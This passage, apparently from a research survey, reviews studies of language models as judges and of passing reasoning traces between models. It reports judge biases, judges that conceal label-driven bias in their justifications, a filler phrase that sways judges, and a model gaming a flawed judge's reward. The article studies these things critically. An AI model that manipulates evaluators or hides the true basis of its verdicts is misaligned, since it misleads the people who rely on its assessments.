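Faults have negative weights. If a correct diagnosis is worth 5, a safety warning 3 and needless jargon −2, a response with the right diagnosis, no warning and a lot of jargon scores (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. The formula does not use the critiques.

Other judges choose the better of two responses, and researchers report how often the choice matches a human or reference label. For judges that give grades, researchers usually report a correlation with human grades. One such measure is Kendall's τ:

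τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the judge and the humans put 70% of pairs in the same order.

Human labels are an imperfect standard. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite annotator agreement of only 66% and 63% in two widely used datasets. They therefore tested judges without labels, by showing each pair of answers in both orders and checking whether the preference changed. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were inconsistent in about a third of cases on complex tasks.

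### Do reasoning models make better judges?

In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models as judges on two tasks. In the first, the judge listed the errors in a translation and rated how serious each was. In the second, it graded summaries of news articles for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the article. The table gives the correlation with human scores, first for the reasoning model and then for its non-reasoning counterpart.

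| Reasoning model / counterpart | Summaries, average | Summaries, consistency only | English–German translation | Chinese–English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.51 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.52 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.36 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.39 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
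| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 / 0.35 | 0.24 / 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.49 |

The non-reasoning models usually did better, though o3-mini was clearly ahead on these translations. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also increased its correlation on English–German translation from 0.47 to 0.58, but made almost no difference on summaries. In one poor trace, R1 found two minor problems with wording and structure and overestimated their severity.

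Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They had three small Qwen3 models choose the better response in pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was 19 points on reasoning problems and on difficult chat questions, but only 4 points on safety questions and 1 point on ordinary chat. Giving the same model seven solved examples instead raised its average by 4.5 points and used more than four times as much computation as reasoning did.

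Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies made their comparisons. Jayarao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a single model, while Larionov and colleagues compared separate models, such as R1 and V3, which also differ in their training. Larionov and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed GPT-4o-mini was the counterpart of o3-mini, because OpenAI has not published details of either model.

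Whether reasoning helps a judge seems to depend more on the task than on the model's size. On reasoning problems, a judge can work through the steps and find the mistake, whereas a grade for fluency has to match an impression. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of four models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between responses. The two versions of each model differed in accuracy by at most 1.6 points. One of the four was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the size that gained so much on RewardBench, so whether small models benefit from reasoning depends on the task.

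But the task can't be the whole explanation. A judge can check step by step whether a summary is consistent with its article, and R1 was far better at this than V3, but o3-mini was far worse at it than GPT-4o-mini. Larionov and colleagues suggest that R1's weaknesses may come from too little multilingual data or a lack of training for evaluation, but they did not test this.

Reasoning also isn't always the best way to improve a judge. On safety questions, Jayarao and colleagues raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 95% by giving it a detailed list of criteria, while reasoning raised it to 88%. Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent, while having them write their own criteria first reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16%. Fixed criteria make a judge less likely to apply different standards to each pair.

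### Biases of reasoning judges

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added misleading information to the prompts of two reasoning models, R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from it, and three non-reasoning models. In one test they claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer, and in another they added an endorsement of it from an authority. They used four datasets of human preferences and four sets of factual questions. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their results and rounded.

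| Judge | Majority opinion, preferences | Majority opinion, facts | Authority, preferences | Authority, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests of majority opinion, R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four preference datasets, and the distilled Llama lost less than the original on three. These figures don't support their claim that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion. It would be fairer to say that reasoning gave incomplete protection, since R1's accuracy still fell from 73% to 37% on one dataset. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, was the least affected on the preference datasets, so the choice of model family mattered at least as much as reasoning.

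Small differences in the table mean little, because V3's accuracy on Emerton, one of the preference datasets, ranged from 54% to 70% across the four experiments before the researchers added anything to the prompt. This variation makes it hard to interpret the surprising finding that endorsing a wrong answer sometimes raised accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the endorsement may prompt the judge to check more carefully, but chance could also explain much of the increase.

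The order of the responses had a larger effect. On Emerton, R1 was right 85% of the time when the better response came second and 60% when it came first, compared with 93% and 39% for V3. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the correct response lowered R1's accuracy on Emerton from 68% to 56% and V3's from 70% to 40%. One such sentence was a remark that Answer A was going hiking at the weekend. On factual questions, irrelevant sentences changed R1's accuracy by no more than 4 points.

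Wang and colleagues suspected that R1 favours the later response because its training data put conclusions after long stretches of reasoning, so the first response looks like a step towards the second. When they tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, the judges favoured the later one more often. The phrase contains no information about either response, so a writer could influence a judge just by imitating reflection. But V3 showed a similar shift, so the effect isn't specific to reasoning models. The interruption itself may also account for some of the shift.

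Warnings and examples helped somewhat. On the dataset where the researchers tested remedies for majority opinion, R1's accuracy under that pressure was 50%. It rose to 57% when they asked R1 to check itself for bias, to 68% with specific warnings, and to 75% with five worked examples. Jayarao and colleagues found a more consistent benefit from reasoning itself. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model kept the same verdict 91% of the time when they swapped the responses, up from 83%, and 83% of the time when they padded the worse response with extra words, up from 74%.

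A biased judge would do less harm if its rationale disclosed the bias, but this is rare. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses with a date (2025 or 1950) or a source (human, expert, language model or unknown). Both judges tested, GPT-4o and a Gemini model, changed some verdicts when the labels were swapped, generally in favour of responses labelled as newer or human-written, but never mentioned the labels in their justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to six judges. On a set of factual questions, four of the six never mentioned the date. These results resemble those of the cue tests, but the omission is harder to excuse here because a judge's task includes explaining how it compared the responses.

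### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Even without a planted label, a judge may choose the right response for a poor reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second response, noting that the first left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags. They also faulted the second for omitting the idea of playing in advance.

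OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response, but o3's rationale included three of the experts' four points and o3-mini's included none. o3-mini's rationale listed as strengths the emoji, the clear labels, and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. This rationale supports the verdict, because each point favours the chosen response, but the points are much weaker than the ones it missed.

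To measure this, the researchers split the human explanations into individual reasons and had another model match them with the judge's reasons. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a vague remark could not be counted several times. The score is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovered. Among the 19 models, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower. The best models reached only about 0.4. The researchers call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term seems too strong, since a judge that picks out emoji before character counts may just be checking the responses poorly.

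Lai and colleagues used a pass-or-fail version of the test. They took the verdicts that matched the human label and counted how many had rationales that missed the decisive reasons in a reference explanation. The table gives their results on HelpSteer3, first for each model's non-reasoning version and then for its reasoning version.

| Model | Verdict matches the label | Right verdict, but the rationale fails |
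|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% / 76.0% | 20.5% / 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% / 79.9% | 15.7% / 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% / 72.5% | 44.8% / 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% / 77.5% | 24.9% / 29.5% |

Reasoning therefore improved the rationales of three models while barely changing their accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest failure rate of the models tested, at 5.6%, which is not surprising because it also wrote the reference explanations and decided which rationales passed. It is safer to compare results within each row than between companies.

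Human or model references may also omit good reasons. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, reduced this problem by planting a known error in one of the two responses. For correct verdicts only, they checked whether the rationale identified the relevant error or standard of comparison instead of just restating the verdict. On a set of harder cases, 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales passed, compared with 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

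Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, did without reference explanations altogether and split the quality of a rationale into three parts. Soundness is whether its claims are true and its inferences valid. Coverage is whether it addresses the differences that matter, which a separate model lists without seeing the verdict. Decision support is whether the verdict follows from what the rationale has established. To calculate the third part, they give each criterion a weight and a range of values from −1, strongly favouring response B, to +1, strongly favouring response A. For a verdict in favour of A,

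support = sum over criteria of (weight × lowest value in the range)

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and style a weight of 0.3. The rationale shows that A is much more accurate, so accuracy ranges from 0.5 to 1, but it omits style, which could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Support is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, which is just above zero, so A wins even if B has far better style. If the rationale shows only a slight advantage in accuracy, with a range of 0.2 to 1, support is −0.16 and the verdict doesn't follow. The method treats silence about a criterion differently from a statement that the responses are equal on it.

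Rewarding a judge model only for correct verdicts does not reliably improve its rationales. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had failing rationales rose from 40% to 47%. The change was small and inconsistent for an 8-billion-parameter model.

A judge's poor reasons can matter even if nobody reads them. If the judge rewards bullet points instead of content, a model it trains will learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues used two judges with nearly equal accuracy to train copies of the same model. On HelpSteer3, the rationale failed in 59% of one judge's correct verdicts and 40% of the other's. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but the copy trained by the first judge became much worse on independent tests while the other improved. The judges may have differed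 in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the rationales predicted the failure.

### Critique first, verdict first, or no critique

Zhang and colleagues compared what happens when a judge writes its critique before its verdict, writes the verdict first, or gives only a verdict. The judges were the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. Their verdicts served as rewards for training two other small models on medical and scientific questions. The two judges, two trained models and two subjects made eight settings. Each subject had two test sets, which gave 16 comparisons of the trained models.

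To measure critique–verdict consistency, a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each critique logically supported its verdict, given the response and the criterion. A verdict of true passed only if the critique supported every required part of the criterion. A verdict of false passed if the critique identified at least one part that was missing, contradicted or insufficient. Judgments failed if the critique contradicted the verdict or was too vague to justify it. Consistency is the share of judgments that passed.

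Verdict-first judgments were more consistent than critique-first ones in seven of the eight settings. They were also the most accurate of the three versions in five settings, though accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three stronger models, not human labels. Putting the verdict before the critique made judges better at recognising criteria that a response had met but worse at recognising those it had not, so part of the change was a shift towards leniency. In seven settings, verdict-first judgments were the least affected by instructions to be stricter or more generous. Verdicts without critiques were the most repeatable.

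Verdict-first judging also produced the best or joint-best trained model in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The table gives each trained model's score out of 100, averaged over the four test sets.

| Judge and trained model | Critique first | Verdict only | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained | 27.0 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained | 41.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
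| GPT-OSS-20B judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained | 28.9 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |

Most of the advantage of verdict-first judging comes from the small judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Verdict-first judging was best or tied in all eight comparisons with that judge, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter model as both judge and trained model, verdict-first judging beat critique-first on three of the four test sets, but it lost by more on the fourth than it gained on the other three combined.

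Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. Their best evidence is the first row of the table. On one of the science tests, the trained model scored 30.2 with a judge that wrote its critique first, 34.0 with one that gave only a verdict, and 34.6 with one that gave its verdict before the critique. Most of the gain came from removing the earlier critique rather than adding a later one. GPT-OSS-20B may write better critiques. It is also a reasoning model, so if it wrote a trace before its output, the verdict came first only in the visible text.

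A critique written after the verdict can't have directly improved it. The small remaining advantage over verdicts alone might be chance, or it might arise because the judge reads the request for a justification before giving its verdict.

Consistency between a judge's critiques and verdicts was also a poor guide to how useful the judge was for training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10, consistency fell in seven of eight settings, yet the trained models did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the finer scores, which distinguish between responses that would otherwise tie. Consistency probably matters little here because the model in training receives only the reward, not the critique.

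A judge's critique matters more when another model reads it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a judge write feedback on a response, then had the model that wrote the response revise it once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1 to 23 points. To keep the judge from passing on the grading criteria, the researchers let it see them only while choosing from eight general kinds of advice, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. A separate call then wrote the feedback without access to the criteria. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B helped more than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B in every comparison.

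### Why a later critique can match a verdict it did not cause

A judge model that has already written "false" has that word in its context when it writes its critique, and only has to justify it. The audit measures whether the critique and verdict are consistent, so a judge that always produced a plausible but made-up reason would get a perfect score. If the critique comes first, it has to anticipate the verdict, and the judge may then give a verdict that doesn't match.

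*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example of an explanation following a choice. The researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. At that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no option had yet been chosen. The researchers then sampled a choice and added it to the text. The model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of cases, and so did its explanations. When the researchers instead supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model gave the supplied reason, so it could report a reason when one existed.

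Verdicts on borderline cases may work the same way. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of writing "true" about a response. In six runs out of ten, it writes "true" and explains how the response meets the criterion, and in the other four it writes "false" and explains what is missing. All ten critiques could pass the audit, although chance alone determined which verdict each one supported. A receiving model that sees only one run would have no sign that the case was close.

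A model's bias toward its own earlier answer may make this worse. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to keep an answer when they could see that they had given it. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. Models then changed their answers in 33% of cases, compared with 31% when the earlier answer was hidden. A developer who wants a verdict checked might therefore do better to present it as another model's work than to ask the judge to reconsider its own.

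A critique written after the verdict can still be true. The judge still has access to the response, and may describe the same feature that led it to write "false". The critique is then faithful even though it had no effect on the verdict, because both have the same cause. The audit can't distinguish such a critique from an invented reason that happens to fit.

Putting the critique before the verdict doesn't prove that the critique caused the verdict, because a model may reach its conclusion early, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also argues. But the results with the small judge suggest that writing the critique first sometimes makes the verdict worse.

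*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes detecting invented reasons by changing irrelevant cues, such as a label on the response, and checking that neither the verdict nor the explanation changes. Like the cue test, this covers only the cues that researchers think of. Changing the feature that the critique cites would be a more direct test. If a judge fails a medical answer for omitting the dose, researchers can add the correct dose and rerun the judge several times. If the judge still fails the answer just as often, the missing dose probably didn't decide the verdict, though another fault might also have been enough to fail the answer.

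## Do other models reach the same answer when given the reasoning?

An explanation's faithfulness may not matter much when another model uses it to answer the question itself, as long as the explanation leads that model to the right answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this use of reasoning in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* by giving one model's trace to several others and comparing their answers.

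### Agreement and accuracy

The researchers used five models, ranging from Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, with 1.5 billion parameters, to QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The main task was MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical value. To limit answer leakage, the researchers first had OpenAI's o4-mini delete any sentence in the trace that stated the answer. They then put the trace between the tags that normally enclose the receiving model's own reasoning and had that model write its answer.

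Accuracy is how often a model's answer is right, and consistency is how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. On 100 medical questions, sharing a reasoning trace raised consistency from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%. That is a large effect, given that a single model's answers matched across its own runs only about 20% to 50% of the time.

Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. Two models can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is right, and the five models' average accuracy didn't exceed 40% with any shared trace. At 66% consistency, the models must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer in at least 26% of comparisons.

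The table gives the accuracy of each receiving model on the medical questions, with stated answers removed from the traces.

| Source of the trace | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| The receiving model itself | 14% | 24% | 43% | 38% | 41% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
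| OpenThinker-7B | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 31% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

The results for GPT-OSS-20B show that another model's reasoning trace can help or hurt. GPT-OSS-20B's traces raised OpenThinker-7B's accuracy from 24% to 44%, about GPT-OSS-20B's own level. But traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 43% to 24%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% with no written reasoning, so it could have answered many of these questions correctly by ignoring the trace. With only 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The two large changes are credible, but we can conclude little from most of the smaller differences in the table.

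Nemotron, the smallest model, probably copied some answers when the traces included them. It scored 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's complete traces but 26% after o4-mini removed the stated answers. OpenThinker-7B did not depend on the stated answers, scoring 40% with them and 44% without.

The effect was much weaker on a second task, in which the models had to work out an instruction, such as "find the shortest item and return its length", from five examples. Consistency rose from 54% to 62%. The researchers scored these answers by similarity in meaning, not exact match, which may explain the higher baseline.

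### Making traces that models agree on

Pal and colleagues also combined several models to write one trace, sentence by sentence. At each step, the generator models each propose three candidate sentences of up to 15 tokens. Another model, the evaluator, then picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p_i)

N is the number of tokens in the candidate, and p_i is the probability the evaluator gives token i given everything before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token's is 0.1. The chosen sentence joins the trace, and the process repeats until a generator signals that the reasoning is finished or the trace reaches its maximum length.

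With QwQ and DAPO as generators and GPT-OSS-20B as evaluator, this method gave higher consistency than most of the alternatives. But the receiving models' average accuracy was only 40%, compared with 39% when they used GPT-OSS-20B's ordinary traces. The small difference is not surprising, because the evaluator picks the sentence it finds most predictable and does not check whether it is true. The combined trace isn't any single model's account of how it reached an answer, so it can lead other models to the same answer without being faithful to any model's decision.

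Reinforcement learning can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. The researchers trained two small models on the medical task and gave their traces to the same five receivers. For Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the model's own accuracy from 12% to 45%, the receivers' consistency from 25% to 46%, and the receivers' accuracy from 25% to 44%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, training raised the model's own accuracy from 11% to 18% and the receivers' consistency from 11% to 39%, but the receivers' accuracy stayed at about 30%.

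In a small user study, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rated traces from four sources for clarity, ease of following and their confidence that they had understood them. Traces that produced more consistent answers tended to get higher ratings, which Pal and colleagues take as a sign that consistency may reflect what people want from an explanation. Four sources are too few to establish this. The study also provides little evidence about accuracy, because the receiving models' average accuracy ranged only from 38% to 40% across the four. GPT-OSS-20B's traces got the lowest clarity ratings, although they helped other models about as much as the rest did. Many participants lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations, so they judged how the traces read without using them to solve problems.

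### Transfer utility

A complete trace may help a weaker model only through its last few lines. Roytburg and colleagues therefore designed transfer utility to measure how much a trace helps at every stage. Their 84,396 traces covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. A small model received the first three sentences of each correct trace, then the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, it could write up to 1,024 tokens of its own before answering.

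First-order transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy over all depths:

first-order utility = (1/n) × sum of accuracy at each depth

where n is the number of depths. Suppose that the small model's accuracy is 0.2 a quarter of the way through the traces, 0.4 at halfway, 0.7 at three quarters and 0.9 at the end. The utility is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.55. If accuracy stayed at 0.1 until the end and then jumped to 0.9, the utility would be only 0.3, even though the complete traces were equally helpful. Roytburg and colleagues used 50 depths and averaged the results from two small models.

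Stating the answer in the first sentence would give a very high first-order score. The second-order measure is a partial check on this, because it looks at how evenly the small model's first successes are spread along the traces. If h(x) is the share of first successes that come at depth x, then

second-order utility = −(sum of h(x) × log h(x)) / log n

With four depths, the score is 1 if a quarter of the first successes come at each depth. If 85% come at the last depth and 5% at each of the others, it falls to about 0.42. In practice, the score mostly tracks trace length, with a correlation of −0.91, so long traces nearly always scored low.

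The table shows seven of the 12 models. The last two columns give first-order utility on mathematics, first for all prefixes and then only for prefixes in which the answer had not yet appeared.

| Model | Accuracy | First-order rank | Second-order rank | Mathematics, all prefixes | Mathematics, before the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
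| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came eleventh out of 12 on first-order utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer utility trade off, and report a correlation of −0.39 across all combinations of model and dataset. This conclusion seems too strong, because Kimi-K2 and R1, the next most accurate models outside the GPT-OSS family, came first and third on utility, and the overall ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17. It would be safer to conclude that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its traces will help a weaker model.

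Length matters more, with longer traces having higher first-order utility (a correlation of 0.68). GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely, so it may leave out steps that a small model needs but it doesn't. Adjusting for length left the ranking on the logic puzzles mostly intact (a correlation of 0.80 with the original), but changed it a lot on mathematics (0.41) and science (0.44). On those two subjects, much of the measure seems to reflect how much the model writes.

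GPT-OSS-20B ranked ninth on first-order utility, whereas Pal and colleagues found that its traces helped other models as much as any other model's did. The difference in method could explain this, since Pal and colleagues supplied the whole trace and transfer utility averages over partial ones. A short trace can contain everything a receiving model needs and still score poorly on transfer utility because little of it is useful before the end. The tasks and receiving models also differed.

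Common training methods don't obviously encourage traces that help weaker models. On problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, two reward models' scores for the traces were almost uncorrelated with first-order utility.

### Copying the answer or continuing the reasoning

To test for answer leakage, Roytburg and colleagues built a detector for the first appearance of the correct answer in a trace. The answer typically first appeared 87% to 89% of the way through, but in 10% to 16% of traces it appeared before the halfway point. When the researchers used only prefixes that didn't contain the answer, the ranking of the models stayed similar on mathematics and logic (correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 with the original) but less so on science (0.61). Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on mathematics and from second to ninth on science, so part of its lead came from stating answers early. GPT-OSS-120B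 dropped to last on both, so leakage can't explain its poor result. The detector is imperfect, with F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.82 against human labels.

They also tried traces that ended in a wrong answer. Small models were right less often with these, by 33 percentage points on average, but they sometimes still reached the right answer. They tended to do so more often when the trace came from a model whose correct traces were also among the most useful. This suggests that small models don't merely copy conclusions, since copying should have made those models' wrong traces the most harmful.

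*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) more directly separated copying from continuing the reasoning. The study cut each trace into ten segments and gave receiving models progressively more of it. The receivers either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first. Complete traces worked very well in both conditions. The receivers solved 16% to 46% of AIME problems with their own reasoning, but with a stronger model's complete trace they came within 0.2 percentage points of that model's accuracy on average.

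When receiving models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes on AIME came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of first successes came before the trace stated it. The same trace can therefore supply an answer to copy or partial reasoning to build on, depending on whether the receiver can continue reasoning. The 88% somewhat overstates how much the trace helped, because it includes problems the receiver could have solved alone.

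Cheng and colleagues excluded those problems in a closer analysis of 494 prefixes that led to a first success before the answer appeared. About half of these prefixes mainly gave the receiver an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations, and almost all the others gave it intermediate results. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

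Results differed in other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with multiple-choice questions on a broad range of topics, 64% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the reasoning, even when the receiver had to answer at once, probably because it already knew much of the material. In logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, receivers that had to answer at once had seen an average of 83% of those parts when they first got the whole solution right, compared with 38% for receivers that could continue reasoning.

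Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement between receivers could show that a partial trace was sufficient. On AIME, when receivers answered immediately, they stopped each trace as soon as four receivers agreed, and the agreed answers were 12 percentage points less accurate than the original model's. Requiring the same agreement at two consecutive steps made accuracy 1.5 points higher than the original model's while using only 82% of the trace. Early agreement was often a shared mistake that more of the trace would correct, while agreement that persisted usually came after the trace had stated the answer.

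### Which models benefit

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found less benefit from partial traces. They gave each model problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. On the mathematics problems that met this criterion for all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. Traces from the model that had supplied a model's training examples helped it no more than traces from other models.

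The choice of problems explains part of the difference from Cheng and colleagues. The 9.2% applies to problems that every model in the group failed, which are likely to be the hardest. On the problems that each individual model had failed, the rate with help was between 20% and 35%. Some models reached 47% on shared coding problems, but most of the guidance there already contained the answer. A partial trace seems to help most when the receiving model is able to complete the remaining steps.

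A model that reasons well on its own also may not handle someone else's text well. Li and Goyal gave models problems they could solve, then interrupted them by inserting reasoning about a different question. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 models at mathematics, reached the right answer only 33% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, which scored far lower on the benchmarks, did so 98% of the time.

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, put the trace in the prompt, which is closer to how a developer would normally pass it to another model. They paired four senders with seven receivers. The receivers reached the sender's conclusion on about 97% of grade-school arithmetic problems and 80% of commonsense questions. The senders were instructed to finish with the answer, so the receivers may have copied it in some cases.

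Receivers given a correct trace solved, on average, 73% of the arithmetic problems they had got wrong alone. The rate varied much more by receiver (49% to 99%) than by sender (67% to 73%). Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the ability to benefit from reasoning depends mainly on the receiver, but their baselines are questionable. Llama 3.1 70B solved only 304 of 833 arithmetic problems alone, presumably because the prompt asked for a bare answer. It might have improved almost as much by writing its own reasoning. Gemma 3 12B answered only 50 of 757 four-option science questions correctly alone, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a formatting problem. It then appeared to benefit more from traces than any other receiver on those questions.

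How well a trace transfers also depends on the pairing of sender and receiver. *CoT-X* (2025) found that traces transfer better within a model family, and that R1's traces helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3's traces helped R1 models. Roytburg and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind. When they used a Qwen model as the receiver, models built on Qwen rose by an average of two places in the mathematics ranking, one in science and half a place in logic. The rankings were otherwise fairly stable across receivers. On a subset of the mathematics problems, even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave nearly the same ranking as the small Phi-3-Mini.

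### Can a weak model check the trace?

A model that can follow a trace to the right answer might still miss an error in the trace. Roytburg and colleagues therefore gave small models a problem and a complete trace, and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces were real failed attempts at problems that most of the reasoning models had got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced others by inserting an error into a correct trace and carrying it through to the conclusion.

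In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini was better at checking the models whose traces had high transfer utility. It caught 81% of R1's natural failures and 73% of Kimi-K2's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Across the models, first-order utility correlated with the checker's F1 score at 0.81 for natural failures and 0.85 for inserted errors. Adjusting for length lowered these correlations to 0.58 and 0.75. Phi-3-Mini could solve only about 21% of the problems itself, so a weak model can sometimes check work that it couldn't have produced.

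The pattern was weaker with other checkers. For OLMo-3-7B, the correlation on natural failures was only 0.14. OLMo caught 80% of Gemma-3-27B's wrong traces and 39% of R1's, although R1 ranked well above Gemma on transfer utility. The weakest checker, Llama-3.2-1B, performed at about chance or worse on mathematics. On the logic puzzles with inserted errors, higher utility went with fewer false alarms from Phi, but not with more errors caught.

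On graduate-level science, all three checkers were close to chance. Phi caught none of Kimi-K2's natural failures and 2.5% of R1's, even though those two models had the second and third highest transfer utility on that subject. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can recheck arithmetic from the trace but can't verify a scientific fact it doesn't know. A model's traces may therefore be very helpful when they are right, even though their errors are very hard to catch.

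### When agents exchange traces

In multi-agent systems, several models may answer the same question, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. Sakib and Das (2026) tested this in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* with two older models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B. Neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here, but both wrote out reasoning for their answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw both sets of reasoning and chose again.

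| Subject and number of questions | Model revising | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, 58 | Phi-3 | 60% | 93% | 20 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity, 58 | Gemma-2 | 88% | 93% | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning, 110 | Phi-3 | 95% | 98% | 6 | 2 |
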